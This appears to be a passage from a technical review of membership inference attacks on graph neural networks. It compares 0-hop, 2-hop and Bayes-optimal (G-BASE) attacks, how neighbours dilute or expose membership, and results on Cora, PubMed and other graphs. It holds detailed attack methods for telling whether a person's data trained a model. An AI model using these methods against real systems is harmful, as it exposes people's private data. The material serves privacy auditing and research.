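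The target models on Cora also differed: the 2021 result given above is for GraphSAGE, while the retest attacked a GCN. Only GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours', so the two models may respond quite differently when the neighbours are missing. In the retest, Lassila and colleagues tuned each target model but accepted only settings with an average gap of at least 8 points between training and test accuracy, since models with very small gaps are often too difficult to attack for a useful comparison. They describe the resulting gaps as realistic. The 2021 targets on Cora had fewer papers to train on, which usually means more overfitting and stronger attacks, but that alone would not explain why the ranking of the attacks changed.

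He and colleagues measured accuracy, while the retest measured AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off. The 2-hop outputs could have improved the 2021 classifier's cut-off without improving its ranking, and a gain of 1.3 points is small enough for this to be possible. But the difference in measures can't explain the retest's lower numbers, because an attack's best accuracy is no higher than its AUC unless its ROC curve has an unusual shape. The retest's combined attack on Cora, with an AUC of 0.642, was therefore much weaker than the 2021 attack, which had an accuracy of 0.767.

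Both experiments support starting with the 0-hop query. It did almost as well as the combined attack in one experiment and clearly better in the other, and it requires the least knowledge from the attacker. Their results differ on whether the attacker should add a 2-hop query. The retest is the better evidence for its own setup because it covers ten target models per dataset. But it tested only one way of using neighbours, with half of the edges missing and a single rule for every node, and other ways may do better.

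### Queries of other depths

Features travel only one edge per layer, so a useful query extends no more hops from a node than the target model has layers. He et al. attacked two-layer models and point out that extending a query beyond two hops would therefore not help.

In a GCN, nodes three steps from the target node can still have a small effect. Their features never reach the target, but the GCN formula divides each neighbour's contribution by √(*d*_u *d*_v), where *d* is a node's number of neighbours plus one. Suppose a node two steps from the target has five neighbours in the full graph, but only one of them is within two steps of the target. In a query that stops at two hops, that node's *d* is 2 instead of 6, so its features count for √3, or about 1.7, times as much. An attacker who knows how many neighbours are missing could correct this by attaching the same number of blank nodes,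 since only the number of missing neighbours matters. The other three designs don't use *d*, so the correction would make no difference to them.

An attacker who doesn't know how many layers the target model has can sometimes find out with a few queries. They change the features of a node three steps from the central node and check whether the central node's output changes. If it does, the model has at least three layers. Random sampling of neighbours, as in GraphSAGE, would make this test less reliable because the output can change between identical queries.

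Complete queries quickly become impractical as models get deeper. In a network where everyone has ten friends, up to 100 other people are within two steps of a person, and up to 910 are within three. An attacker would rarely know the features of all these people.

In Khosla's definition of the attack, the input depends on a rule for selecting neighbours as well as on the number of hops. The rule might select the neighbours within a chosen subgraph, a random sample of neighbours, or all the neighbours in the full graph. Two attackers who both send 2-hop queries can therefore send very different inputs for the same node, as He and colleagues and Lassila and colleagues did.

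A 1-hop query, which contains only the node and its direct neighbours, is an obvious compromise. In the chain of friends, it works perfectly for Ella. Her only neighbour, Farid, is also a member, so the query contains exactly the training graph. It works much less well for Farid, because his neighbours include Grace. The table gives the outputs of the GNN that averages twice.

| Person | In training | 0-hop query | 1-hop query | 2-hop query |
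|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Farid | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5.1 |

For Farid, the 2-hop query comes closest to the training output, even though it includes both non-members, because Grace's hours lower his result and Hugo's raise it again. The best depth depends on which people are nearby, so an attacker who doesn't know which neighbours are members can't choose it in advance. Even a perfect match with the training output helps the attacker only if non-members get different outputs.

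He and colleagues left 1-hop queries to future work in their 2021 paper. They may have tried them later, because a diagram caption on their project page describes a combined attack that uses 0-hop, 1-hop and 2-hop queries. The page gives no accuracy for this version. The lead author's doctoral dissertation, *Privacy Risk Assessment of Emerging Machine Learning Paradigms* (He, 2023), lists the work only as a 2021 technical report and has no chapter on it.

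## When neighbours hide membership and when they expose it

On Cora, the 2-hop attack misclassified more non-members as members than the 0-hop attack did. He et al. suggest this happens because the query for a non-member may include members, whose features the GNN mixes into the output. If so, the effect of neighbours should depend on which nodes are connected, and in some graphs neighbours should make members easier to identify.

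### The dilution argument

The argument has four steps.

1. A GNN's output for a node depends on the features of nearby nodes as well as its own.
2. Training makes the model more confident about members than about non-members.
3. The attacker doesn't know who the members are, so a 2-hop query usually includes both members and non-members.
4. A non-member's output therefore picks up some of the members' confidence, and a member's output loses some. The two become harder to tell apart.

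Suppose an attack gives members an average score of 0.9 and non-members 0.6 when it queries each node alone. When the query includes neighbours, half of the score comes from the node and half from its neighbours' average score.

| Query | Member's score | Non-member's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Half the neighbours are members | 0.825 | 0.675 | 0.15 |
| All neighbours have the node's own status | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

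More generally,

gap = 0.30 × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(*m* − *n*)],

where *s* is the node's own share of the score, *m* is the share of members among a member's neighbours, and *n* is the share of members among a non-member's neighbours. If *s* is one half and every neighbour has the opposite status, the gap disappears.

A smaller gap does not necessarily make the attack much worse, because averaging also reduces the random differences between nodes. Suppose individual scores vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each node has four neighbours. The attack's AUC is about 0.86 for nodes alone. Averaging with an even mix of member and non-member neighbours halves the gap but lowers the AUC only to about 0.82. If the neighbours all share the node's status, the AUC rises to 0.97, because the attacker has five noisy measurements of the same fact. So neighbours can help the attacker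 a great deal if members are mostly connected to other members.

The example simplifies step 4. A GNN averages features, not confidence, so a member's features may not raise the model's confidence about a neighbouring node.

The errors He and colleagues found also fit the argument only partly. Dilution should make members look less like members, but the 0-hop and 2-hop attacks identified a similar share of members. A simpler explanation for the extra false positives is that neighbours help the model classify new nodes, whether or not they are members. On Cora, GraphSAGE classified 79.0% of new papers correctly with 2-hop queries, compared with 68.4% for an ordinary neural network that used only the papers' words. When a model has good evidence about a non-member, its prediction will be confident, and an attack based on confidence will misclassify that node as a member.

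### Changing the edges but not the model

Khosla tested the effect of neighbours more directly by training GNNs and then querying the same fixed models with different edges. The experiment used Cora, PubMed and Chameleon, with 10% or 50% of the nodes in the training graph. There were three kinds of query:

- *Original edges* connect members to members and non-members to non-members, with no edges between the two groups.
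- *All edges* come from the full graph. For these two-layer models, this is the same as a complete 2-hop query.
- *No edges* leaves each node alone, much like a 0-hop query.

Khosla used no shadow models and gave the attack classifier the true membership of 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the nodes, then tested it on the rest. The classifier also received all the posteriors and the loss. This setup avoids errors that a poor shadow model would cause, so differences between the queries are easier to attribute to the edges. It also makes the attacker unrealistically well informed, so the size of the leak matters less here than how it changes.

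The training graphs came from two sampling methods. *Random sampling* picks nodes independently. *Snowball sampling* starts with ten random nodes from each class, adds up to three neighbours of each, and repeats this step for the newly added nodes. The training graph keeps only the edges followed during sampling.

The table shows the membership advantage (TPR minus FPR) when half of the nodes were members and the attacker knew the status of 10% of the nodes.

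| Data and design | Random: original | Random: all | Random: none | Snowball: original | Snowball: all | Snowball: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Cora, GAT | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Chameleon, GCN | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Chameleon, GAT | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
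| Chameleon, GraphSAGE | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| PubMed, GCN | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| PubMed, GAT | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The original edges leaked most in every row except the GCN on PubMed with snowball sampling, and the results with 10% of nodes in training had the same single exception. The dilution argument predicts this, since every neighbour in these queries has the same membership status as the node. But members also get exactly the input they had in training, which could raise the model's confidence by itself, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

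An attacker who doesn't already know the members couldn't send these queries. The number of neighbours a node has in the original graph can also reveal membership. In the random 10% samples of Cora, Khosla found that members had only 0.3 neighbours on average. Non-members would keep about 3.5 of the average 3.9 neighbours in the full graph, so an attack classifier could learn to recognise outputs from well-connected nodes without detecting any memorisation.

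In the GCNs trained on these small samples, the extra edges seem to have hidden members mainly by changing the members' own outputs. The membership advantage was 0.76 with the original edges, 0.63 with none and 0.24 with all of them. Without edges there are no neighbours to count, so the models clearly responded differently to members. Adding all the edges hid most of this difference. Non-members' queries hardly changed, because only about one in ten of a non-member's neighbours is a member in these samples. Members went from an average of 0.3 neighbours to nearly four, most of them non-members. He and colleagues had suggested that non-members start to look like members, but this effect is probably smaller here.

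### GraphSAGE and GAT

With random sampling, querying without edges leaked more than querying with all edges for every GCN and GAT that Khosla tested. This agrees with the 0-hop attack's advantage in the previous section. But for GraphSAGE, querying with all edges leaked slightly more in five of six comparisons, including both on Cora, where He et al. had found the opposite.

Khosla suggests that GraphSAGE is less sensitive to the choice of edges because it keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours'. In terms of the formula above, its outputs might have a larger *s*. This explains why extra edges do less harm, but not why they help.

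The two experiments also treat lone nodes differently. In a 0-hop query, the node has an edge to itself, so GraphSAGE uses the node's own features as the neighbours' average. With no edges, that average would normally be zeros. The model's outputs can be quite different in the two cases, so the no-edges results may understate what a GraphSAGE model leaks to a 0-hop attacker.

Yıldırım and Khosla found a different pattern when they tested each node separately with 1,000 shadow models and a likelihood ratio like LiRA's. They estimated the highest odds of membership an attacker could reach for any node. For GCNs trained on a random 25% of Cora, one version of the test gave odds of about 10 to 1 with all edges and 2,200 to 1 with none. For GATs, the odds were about 1,600 to 1 with all edges and 7 to 1 with none.

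A thousand models are too few to measure odds in the thousands accurately, but in all four versions of the test, removing edges exposed members of the GCN's training graph and protected members of the GAT's. In Khosla's experiment, removing edges had helped the attacker against both designs. The two experiments used quite different measures, since membership advantage averages over all nodes, while the highest odds depend on the most exposed ones. It is still unclear why the two designs responded in opposite ways, and an auditor should test queries both with and without edges.

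Edges make a large difference to many individual outputs. Khosla compared the class probabilities a GCN gave each Cora paper with all edges and with none. The comparison used the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence exceeded 0.5 for 29% of papers when the training graph was a random half of Cora, and for 36% when it was a snowball sample. In a model with two classes, a fall in confidence from 95% to 50% gives a divergence of about 0.5.

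### Snowball sampling

In the table, models trained on snowball samples usually leaked more than those trained on random samples. The difference was largest on PubMed, where the attack's advantage against GraphSAGE with the original edges rose from 0.05 to 0.40. On Chameleon, however, the GAT leaked slightly less with the original edges when trained on a snowball sample.

Khosla attributes the increase to uneven coverage. Snowball samples concentrate on a few regions of the graph, so the model repeatedly trains on similar neighbourhoods and behaves differently in the rest of the graph.

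The dilution argument gives another reason. Snowball sampling adds people through their friends, so a member's friends are more likely than a non-member's to be members. This makes *m* larger than *n* in the formula, so neighbours carry information about membership. With random sampling, *m* and *n* are about equal. This difference could explain why, on Cora and PubMed, models trained on snowball samples leaked more with all edges than with none in 11 of 12 comparisons.

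Memorisation may not explain all of the increase. Snowball sampling is more likely to include well-connected nodes, so an attacker who knows how the trainer collected the data can guess that those nodes are members without querying the model. An attack classifier trained on true membership labels could learn the same association from the model's outputs.

That shortcut may explain the exception on PubMed, where the GCN's advantage rose from 0.16 with the original edges to 0.26 with all of them. A GCN's weights, 1/√(*d*_u *d*_v), don't always add up to one. If a node's *d* (its number of neighbours plus one) is 16 and its neighbours' is 4, the weights add up to about 2, compared with 1 if the node's own *d* is also 4. Well-connected nodes can therefore have larger values before the conversion to posteriors, and larger values usually mean more confident predictions. GAT's weights always add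 up to one and GraphSAGE takes an average, so neither has this effect, and neither showed the exception. Much of the clue would be missing with the original edges, because the snowball sample leaves out many of its members' connections.

Running the same attack on a GNN trained on a different sample would test this. Any remaining advantage would come from which nodes the trainer selected, not from training on them. An attacker can use either signal, but protecting the model's outputs does little against the selection signal.

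Yıldırım and Khosla also found that snowball sampling increased the estimated leak on Cora but slightly reduced it on Citeseer.

### Neighbours often get the same verdict

The two settings that Olatunji and colleagues defined provide another test of dilution. The attack should do better in TSTS, where a query never mixes members and non-members, than in TSTF, and the researchers expected it to.

Olatunji and colleagues' attack did about equally well in both settings on Cora and Citeseer, and worse in TSTS on Flickr. The Cora and Citeseer results are not very surprising, because nodes in those training graphs had only 1.1 and 0.4 neighbours on average, too few to dilute much. The Flickr result is harder to reconcile with the argument. Unlike Khosla, Olatunji and colleagues had to learn their attack from a shadow model, so a poor match between the shadow and target models could have hidden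 a real difference.

On Reddit, which could be fully tested only in TSTS, results depended heavily on the model's architecture. The attack's precision was 0.81 against a GCN and 0.74 against SGC, a simplified GCN. Against GAT and GraphSAGE, the attack was close to guessing even though neighbours had the same membership status, which can only strengthen an existing difference between members and non-members.

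Olatunji and colleagues also looked at how the attack's errors were distributed across Flickr in TSTF. For each node, they calculated the share of its neighbours with the same true membership status and the share for which the attack made the same prediction. The attack tended to make the same prediction for neighbouring nodes even though its classifier had no information about the edges, so the neighbours' posteriors must have been similar.

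This made the attack fail differently against GAT and GraphSAGE. It missed members together with their neighbours against GAT, while against GraphSAGE it often identified a member correctly but also labelled that member's non-member neighbours as members. If the graph were a friendship network of patients, the friends of a correctly identified patient would be especially likely to be wrongly labelled as members.

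We would expect neighbours to have similar posteriors if a GNN mixes their features. But connected nodes often resemble each other anyway, so even a model that ignores edges might give them similar posteriors. Repeating the analysis without edges would show how much of the similarity comes from mixing.

### Which nodes are most exposed

He and colleagues divided nodes into groups by three properties and measured the attack's AUC in each group. *Density* is the number of edges in a node's 2-hop neighbourhood divided by the maximum possible number. *Feature similarity* is the average cosine similarity between a node's features and those in its 2-hop neighbourhood. It is 1 for identical features and 0 for papers with no words in common. The table gives their examples, all from attacks on GraphSAGE.

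| Property | Data and attack | AUC in the lowest group | AUC in the highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours | Cora, 0-hop | 0.849 | 0.775 |
| Density | Cora-full, 0-hop | 0.799 | 0.867 |
| Feature similarity | Citeseer, 2-hop | 0.657 | 0.829 |

Having many neighbours may reduce a node's own influence on the model. But a node in a dense neighbourhood, where the neighbours are also linked to each other, takes part in more of the training calculations, so the model memorises more about it. Neighbours that are similar to the node would strengthen this effect.

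The first two explanations conflict. A node with many neighbours also contributes to many calculations, so by the second explanation it should be more exposed, not less.

The density result may largely repeat the result for the number of neighbours, since small neighbourhoods can look dense simply because they contain few nodes. Two papers that cite only each other have one edge out of one possible, a density of 1. A paper with ten neighbours that don't cite each other has 10 edges out of 55 possible, a density of 0.18.

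Feature similarity may have the same problem. He et al. define a node's 2-hop neighbourhood graph as including the node itself. If they also included the node when averaging similarity, a paper with no neighbours would have a similarity of exactly 1. Two different papers rarely have a similarity above 0.75, so the highest group could consist mostly of isolated papers. A 2-hop query about an isolated paper is the same as a 0-hop query and matches its training input, which would make the paper easier to attack. Comparing nodes with equal numbers of neighbours would show whether density or similarity matters by itself.

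Other evidence suggests that unusual nodes are more exposed, as unusual examples are in ordinary models. In *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks*, Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues (2025) built artificial graphs with features from Cora and varied their *homophily*, or how often connected nodes share a class. Against GCNs, LiRA's AUC was 0.936 when connected nodes never shared a class and 0.538 when they always did. When neighbours are poor evidence of a node's class, the model has to memorise individual labels to fit its training data.

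They compared models trained with and without a group of nodes, and counted a node as memorised if training on the group raised the probability of its correct class by more than 0.5. By this measure, models memorised 84% of nodes in the graph with no homophily, none in the graph with perfect homophily, and about 10% in Cora, a real graph whose nodes are papers. They also compared each Cora paper with the three papers whose words were most similar. On average, 80% of these had a different subject from the paper if it was memorised, compared with 58% if it wasn't.

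These results make it hard to accept that a node's similarity to its neighbours generally increases the risk. They don't directly contradict those of He and colleagues, because sharing a class with neighbours is different from having similar features. Jamadandi and colleagues also studied semi-supervised training, where the attack reveals which nodes' labels the trainer used.

Homophily doesn't fully explain the leakage either. In Khosla's datasets, an average of 25% of a node's neighbours shared its class in Chameleon, 83% in Cora and 79% in PubMed. Chameleon leaked most, as we would expect, but Cora leaked far more than PubMed despite similar homophily. Olatunji and colleagues found that attacks worked best on Citeseer, then Cora, then PubMed, and noted that the number of features falls in the same order. More features mean more parameters in which to store details about the training data.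 But PubMed also has the fewest classes and several times as many nodes, so we can't tell from three datasets which difference matters.

### The dispute over overfitting

He et al. found a strong correlation between overfitting and attack success. 2-hop attacks on GraphSAGE were 63.7% accurate on Lastfm, where the model's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 16.4 points, and 70.0% accurate on Citeseer, where the gap was 26.1 points. But the datasets also differ in their features, classes and connections, so the correlation alone doesn't show that overfitting caused the difference in attack accuracy.

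Olatunji and colleagues deliberately overfitted models on Flickr, training them until they reached zero training loss or generalised very poorly. The attack had lower precision and recall on these models than on normally trained ones for every design except GAT. The overfitted models also assigned high probabilities to non-members, usually for the wrong class. In the GCN and SGC, the largest posterior was above 0.8 for most members and most non-members.

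This shows that the attack got worse, but the models may not have leaked less. The attack classifier received the posteriors without the nodes' correct classes, so it could not use the fact that the models were usually wrong about non-members. An attacker who knew the classes could label every correctly classified node a member. The last column gives the precision of that rule with equal numbers of members and non-members, if the reported accuracies also held for the attacker's queries.

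| Overfitted design | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Reported attack precision | Precision using correct classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| GAT | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| SGC | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

For three of the four designs, this crude rule would beat the trained attack, so the experiment is weak evidence that overfitting protects members. It does show that an attack based on confidence alone can miss a very large leak.

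Khosla's results show more clearly that the accuracy gap does not fully predict membership advantage. When the GCN was trained on a random 10% of Cora, its gap was 21 points with the original edges and 37 with none, yet the membership advantage was higher with the original edges (0.76 against 0.63). On PubMed, the GCN trained on a snowball sample of half the nodes had a gap of only 1.7 points when queried with all edges, but an advantage of 0.26.

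These findings are compatible if we treat the gap as a minimum for the attacker's advantage, since the crude rule above always achieves an advantage equal to the gap for the queries the attacker sends. Better attacks also use the model's confidence, which can differ between members and non-members even when accuracy hardly does. On PubMed, the gap was 0.017, about one-fifteenth of the advantage that Khosla measured.

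Jamadandi and colleagues distinguish overfitting, or performing poorly on new data, from memorisation, or fitting particular examples through details that don't generalise. A model can memorise a few unusual nodes and still do well on average. Because a GNN's accuracy depends on the edges in the query, an auditor who measures the gap with only one set of edges may miss a larger leak with another.

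## The best possible use of neighbours

In the 2-hop and combined attacks, the attacker adds neighbours to the query but uses only the model's output for the target node. For an attacker with unlimited computing power, Lassila and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that a node was in the training graph, given the model and everything else the attacker knows. An attack that ranks nodes by this probability is *Bayes-optimal*. If the formula's assumptions hold, no other attack with the same information can find more members on average at a given false positive rate.

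### The rule

Training lowers the model's total loss on the training graph. If Farid was in that graph, the model's parameters should fit a graph that includes him. If he wasn't, they should fit the same graph without him. The attacker therefore compares two totals:

*S* = total loss on the training graph with Farid − total loss on it without him.

Most of the terms cancel. In a GNN with *L* layers, adding a node *v* can change predictions only for nodes within *L* edges of it, so

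*S* = ℓ_v + Σ [ℓ_u(with *v*) − ℓ_u(without *v*)], summed over the members *u* within *L* edges of *v*.

Here ℓ_v is the target node's own loss, and the sum is the change in nearby members' losses when the attacker adds *v* to the graph. The attacker calculates all these losses on a graph that contains only members, plus *v* where needed.

The sum carries information because training fits the weights to particular combinations of people. If Farid was next to Ella in the training graph, training adjusted the weights to classify her well using his features, so removing him will probably raise her loss. If he wasn't there, the weights fit Ella without him, and adding him could easily raise her loss.

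Some people would lower their friends' losses in any model, perhaps because they are very typical of their class. The attacker corrects for this by calculating *S* for each shadow model as well. The comparison is the one used in BASE, with *S* in place of the node's own loss:

odds of membership = e^(−*S*) / [average of e^(−*S*_k) over the shadow models] × λ/(1 − λ),

where λ is again the probability of membership before the attack. For a node with no neighbours, *S* is just its own loss and the formula is the same as BASE's.

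The attacker usually doesn't know which other nodes were members, so doesn't know which nodes belong in the query graph or the sum. The full rule therefore calculates the target node's membership probability for every possible combination of the other nodes' memberships. It then averages the results, giving more weight to combinations that are more likely given the target model.

### An example with three people

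In the chain Ella–Farid–Grace, with Hugo left out, the attacker knows that Ella was in the training graph and wants to know whether Farid was too. In the first case, Grace was not in the training graph, so the query graph contains only Ella and Farid. The attacker has two shadow models, one of which was trained on Farid.

| Model | Farid's loss | Ella's loss with Farid | Ella's loss without Farid | *S* | e^(−*S*) |
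|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.22 |
| Shadow model trained on Farid | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Shadow model not trained on Farid | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

For the target, *S* is 0.20 + (0.10 − 0.50) = −0.20. It is negative because Farid's presence lowers Ella's loss by more than his own loss adds. The target's e^(−*S*) is 1.22, and the shadow models' average is 0.70. If Farid was as likely as not to be a member beforehand, the odds that he is one are 1.22/0.70, or about 1.74 to 1, which is a probability of 0.64. Using only Farid's own losses, the probability would be 0.55.

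If both shadow models had also given 1.22, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 1, because Farid's presence would help any such model classify Ella.

Now suppose Grace was a member too. The query graph is then the whole chain, and the attacker has to recalculate all the losses. Farid's loss in the target might be 0.40, and adding him might lower Ella's loss by 0.30 and raise Grace's by 0.20, so *S* is 0.30. If *S* is 0.25 and 0.70 for the two shadow models, the probability is 0.54. An attacker who thinks Grace is equally likely to have been a member or not averages 0.64 and 0.54 to get a probability of 0.59 for Farid.

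### What a 2-hop classifier leaves out

A 2-hop query about Farid returns the model's posteriors for him. Ella's features affect those posteriors, but the attacker never checks how well the model classifies her. Under the optimal rule, the attacker checks this twice, with and without Farid, to measure his effect on her prediction. A classifier that receives only Farid's posteriors cannot recover that effect.

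Under the optimal rule, the attacker's query includes only the neighbours they currently assume to be members, rather than every neighbour they know about. If the assumption is right, and the training graph kept all the edges between members, the query reproduces Farid's training input.

This requires much more knowledge. The attacker needs the correct classes of Farid's neighbours to calculate their losses. In a two-layer GNN, the sum covers people two edges from Farid, whose own predictions depend on people two edges further away. A complete calculation can therefore involve anyone within four edges of him.

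### G-BASE

Nobody can calculate the full rule exactly for any sizeable graph. Cora has 2,708 papers, so the other papers' memberships have 2^2707 possible combinations, a number with 815 digits. No simple formula gives the probability of each combination given the target model. The rule also requires, for each combination, an average over all the models that training could have produced.

Lassila and colleagues' practical version, G-BASE, replaces both averages with small samples. With eight shadow models, the attacker tries eight guesses at which other nodes were members. Training eight new shadow models for every guess about each of Cora's 2,708 nodes would take 2,708 × 8 × 8 models, or about 173,000. G-BASE reuses the same eight models for every node and guess, although their training graphs don't match the guesses.

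The attacker can guess the other nodes' memberships in three ways:

- *Model-independent sampling* ignores the target model. The attacker flips a coin for each node, which comes up "member" with probability λ.
- *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) starts from a random set of memberships and repeatedly changes a fraction of them. The attacker uses the target's and shadow models' losses to estimate how much more or less likely the new set is. They keep it if it is more likely, and otherwise keep it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods. In the experiments, they discarded the first 1,000 steps and then left 500 steps between samples.
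- *0-hop sampling* starts by running BASE on every node alone. The attacker then flips a biased coin for each node, using its BASE score as the probability of "member".

MCMC takes the most computation but had the lowest AUC in eight of nine tests, which covered three GNN designs on each of PubMed, Flickr and Amazon-Photo. Coin flips did at least as well as the other methods in eight of the nine. Lassila and colleagues suggest that better guesses help little as long as the shadow models' training graphs don't match those guesses.

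On the two small citation networks, however, replacing coin flips with 0-hop sampling raised the share of members found at a 1% FPR from 8.4% to 15.6% on Cora and from 11.3% to 20.3% on Citeseer. BASE identifies members much better in these graphs, so its predictions of which neighbours are members are presumably much better than chance. On Flickr, where BASE is only slightly better than chance, 0-hop sampling lowered G-BASE's AUC from 0.605 to 0.577.

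G-BASE also departs from the proof in its choice of shadow models. The derivation averages over models trained without the target node. Lassila and colleagues interpret this average as covering models that include the node with probability λ, and half of their shadow models trained on it. Including those models lowers high scores. In the first case above, using only the shadow model that did not train on Farid would raise his probability from 0.64 to 0.73.

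Even the full rule is optimal only under simplifying assumptions. The proof assumes that training draws parameters at random, favouring those with a lower total training loss, and that adding one node barely changes which parameters were plausible before training used any labels. Ordinary training may not closely satisfy either one.

### Results on six graphs

Lassila and colleagues compared G-BASE with LiRA, RMIA and BASE, using the same shadow models for all the attacks and the datasets and target models from their retest of the attack classifiers. The tables omit RMIA because its results were almost identical to BASE's, as their equivalence proof predicts. The G-BASE figures for eight shadow models use 0-hop sampling, except on Flickr, where they use coin flips. The first table gives the average AUC over ten target models.

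| Data and target design | LiRA, 8 models | BASE, 8 models | G-BASE, 8 models | LiRA, 128 models | BASE, 128 models | G-BASE, 128 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.774 | 0.892 | 0.827 | 0.784 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.822 | 0.916 | 0.850 | 0.835 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 0.531 | 0.572 | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.575 | 0.631 |
| Flickr, GCN | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.605 | 0.550 | 0.560 | 0.599 |
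| Amazon-Photo, GAT | 0.549 | 0.566 | 0.567 | 0.588 | 0.563 | 0.551 |
| GitHub, GraphSAGE | 0.512 | 0.545 | 0.578 | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.580 |

The second table gives the percentage of members found at a 1% FPR.

| Data | LiRA, 8 models | BASE, 8 models | G-BASE, 8 models | LiRA, 128 models | BASE, 128 models | G-BASE, 128 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 8.2 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 35.5 | 19.8 | 19.2 |
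| Citeseer | 15.7 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 47.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| PubMed | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Flickr | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Amazon-Photo | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 2.5 | about 4 |
| GitHub | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

With eight shadow models, G-BASE clearly had the highest AUC on PubMed, Flickr and GitHub. On PubMed it beat BASE by nearly six points, while results typically varied by about half a point between target models. On Cora and Citeseer, the attacks that ignore neighbours had higher AUCs. G-BASE still matched BASE's true positive rate on both at a 1% FPR, so using neighbours mostly worsened its ranking of less obvious cases.

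At a 0.1% FPR, G-BASE found the most members on all six graphs when the attacker had eight shadow models:

| Data | LiRA | BASE | G-BASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.15% | 3.77% | 5.83% |
| Citeseer | 2.55% | 5.11% | 5.99% |
| PubMed | 0.10% | 0.45% | 1.16% |
| Flickr | 0.08% | 0.24% | 0.46% |
| Amazon-Photo | 0.27% | 0.44% | 0.89% |
| GitHub | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.65% |

The Cora and Citeseer figures are unreliable because 0.1% of the non-members in these small graphs is at most two or three papers. G-BASE's result varied between target models by almost three percentage points on Cora but only 0.3 points on PubMed, so the lead on PubMed is much more convincing.

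With 128 shadow models, LiRA found 20.3% of members on Cora and 27.9% on Citeseer at this strict rate, compared with 9.0% and 10.3% for G-BASE. G-BASE still found more than LiRA on PubMed (1.4% against 1.1%), Flickr (0.5% against 0.3%) and GitHub (0.6% against 0.3%).

G-BASE also works offline. With four out models per node, it had the highest AUC on all four larger graphs, including 0.627 on PubMed and 0.604 on Flickr. The comparison slightly favours G-BASE, because Lassila and colleagues ran it with two settings of its offline correction and reported the better result, but tuned the corrections for BASE and RMIA on a shadow model.

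All these false positive rates depend on a cut-off set using the true membership list. A real attacker lacks that list, but can treat some shadow models, whose members are known, as practice targets and use the average cut-off that works on them. When Lassila and colleagues did this with ten practice targets and aimed for a 1% FPR, G-BASE's actual rate was 1.03% on Cora, 1.14% on Citeseer and 1.01% on PubMed. With RMIA's suggested cut-off of 0.99, which is also meant to give 1%, the attack found no members on Citeseer.

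### Why different attacks lead on different graphs

G-BASE seems to help most when a node's own output reveals little about membership. On PubMed, Flickr and GitHub, BASE is only modestly better than guessing, so even weak evidence from neighbours can improve the ranking. On Cora and Citeseer, a node's own loss is already strong evidence, and G-BASE adds noise from wrong guesses about which nodes were its neighbours.

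The reused shadow models add more noise. One may have trained on Farid but on few of his friends, and another on most of his friends but not on him. Lassila and colleagues point out that the second can have a lower *S* than the first, which blurs the difference between models that trained on Farid and models that didn't. This should weaken the attack most where that difference was clear to begin with, as it was on Cora and Citeseer.

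Amazon-Photo doesn't fit this explanation well. A node's own output reveals little there too, but using neighbours did not improve the AUC with eight shadow models, and G-BASE did worse than BASE with 128. G-BASE differs from BASE in two ways: it queries the target node with its assumed neighbours, and it adds the changes in the neighbours' losses. Running G-BASE without the loss changes would show which difference matters on each graph.

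LiRA gained most from extra shadow models. Going from 8 to 128 more than quadrupled the share of members it found on Cora at a 1% FPR, while BASE's share rose by only about a quarter. This is because LiRA has to estimate the centre and width of two curves, with only four values for each curve when there are eight models, whereas BASE needs one average per node, which eight models estimate fairly well. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) describes LiRA, RMIA and BASE as versions of the same likelihood-ratio test with different assumptions about how outputs vary. It attributes poor results with few shadow models mainly to the estimation of the curves' widths. It proposes replacing LiRA with BaVarIA, which makes these estimates more stable and helps most with small and intermediate numbers of models.

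This explains why LiRA improved, but not why it improved so much more on Cora and Citeseer. Lassila and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the outputs on each dataset follow a bell curve. Overfitting could also contribute, because the targets trained on these two datasets had the largest gaps between training and test accuracy. That would agree with earlier results from Jebreel and colleagues, who found that LiRA became much weaker when the target overfitted less.

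LiRA's results also show how much G-BASE loses by approximating the Bayes-optimal attack. The exact attack should do at least as well as any other, but with 128 shadow models G-BASE's AUC on Cora is 11 points lower than LiRA's, even though LiRA ignores the neighbours. An obvious way to combine the two would be to fit LiRA's curves to *S* instead of to the node's own output.

Lassila and colleagues regard attacks with many shadow models as a proof of concept, since training so many is often impractical on large datasets. But LiRA's biggest wins were on the two smallest graphs, where an auditor can most easily train 128 models.

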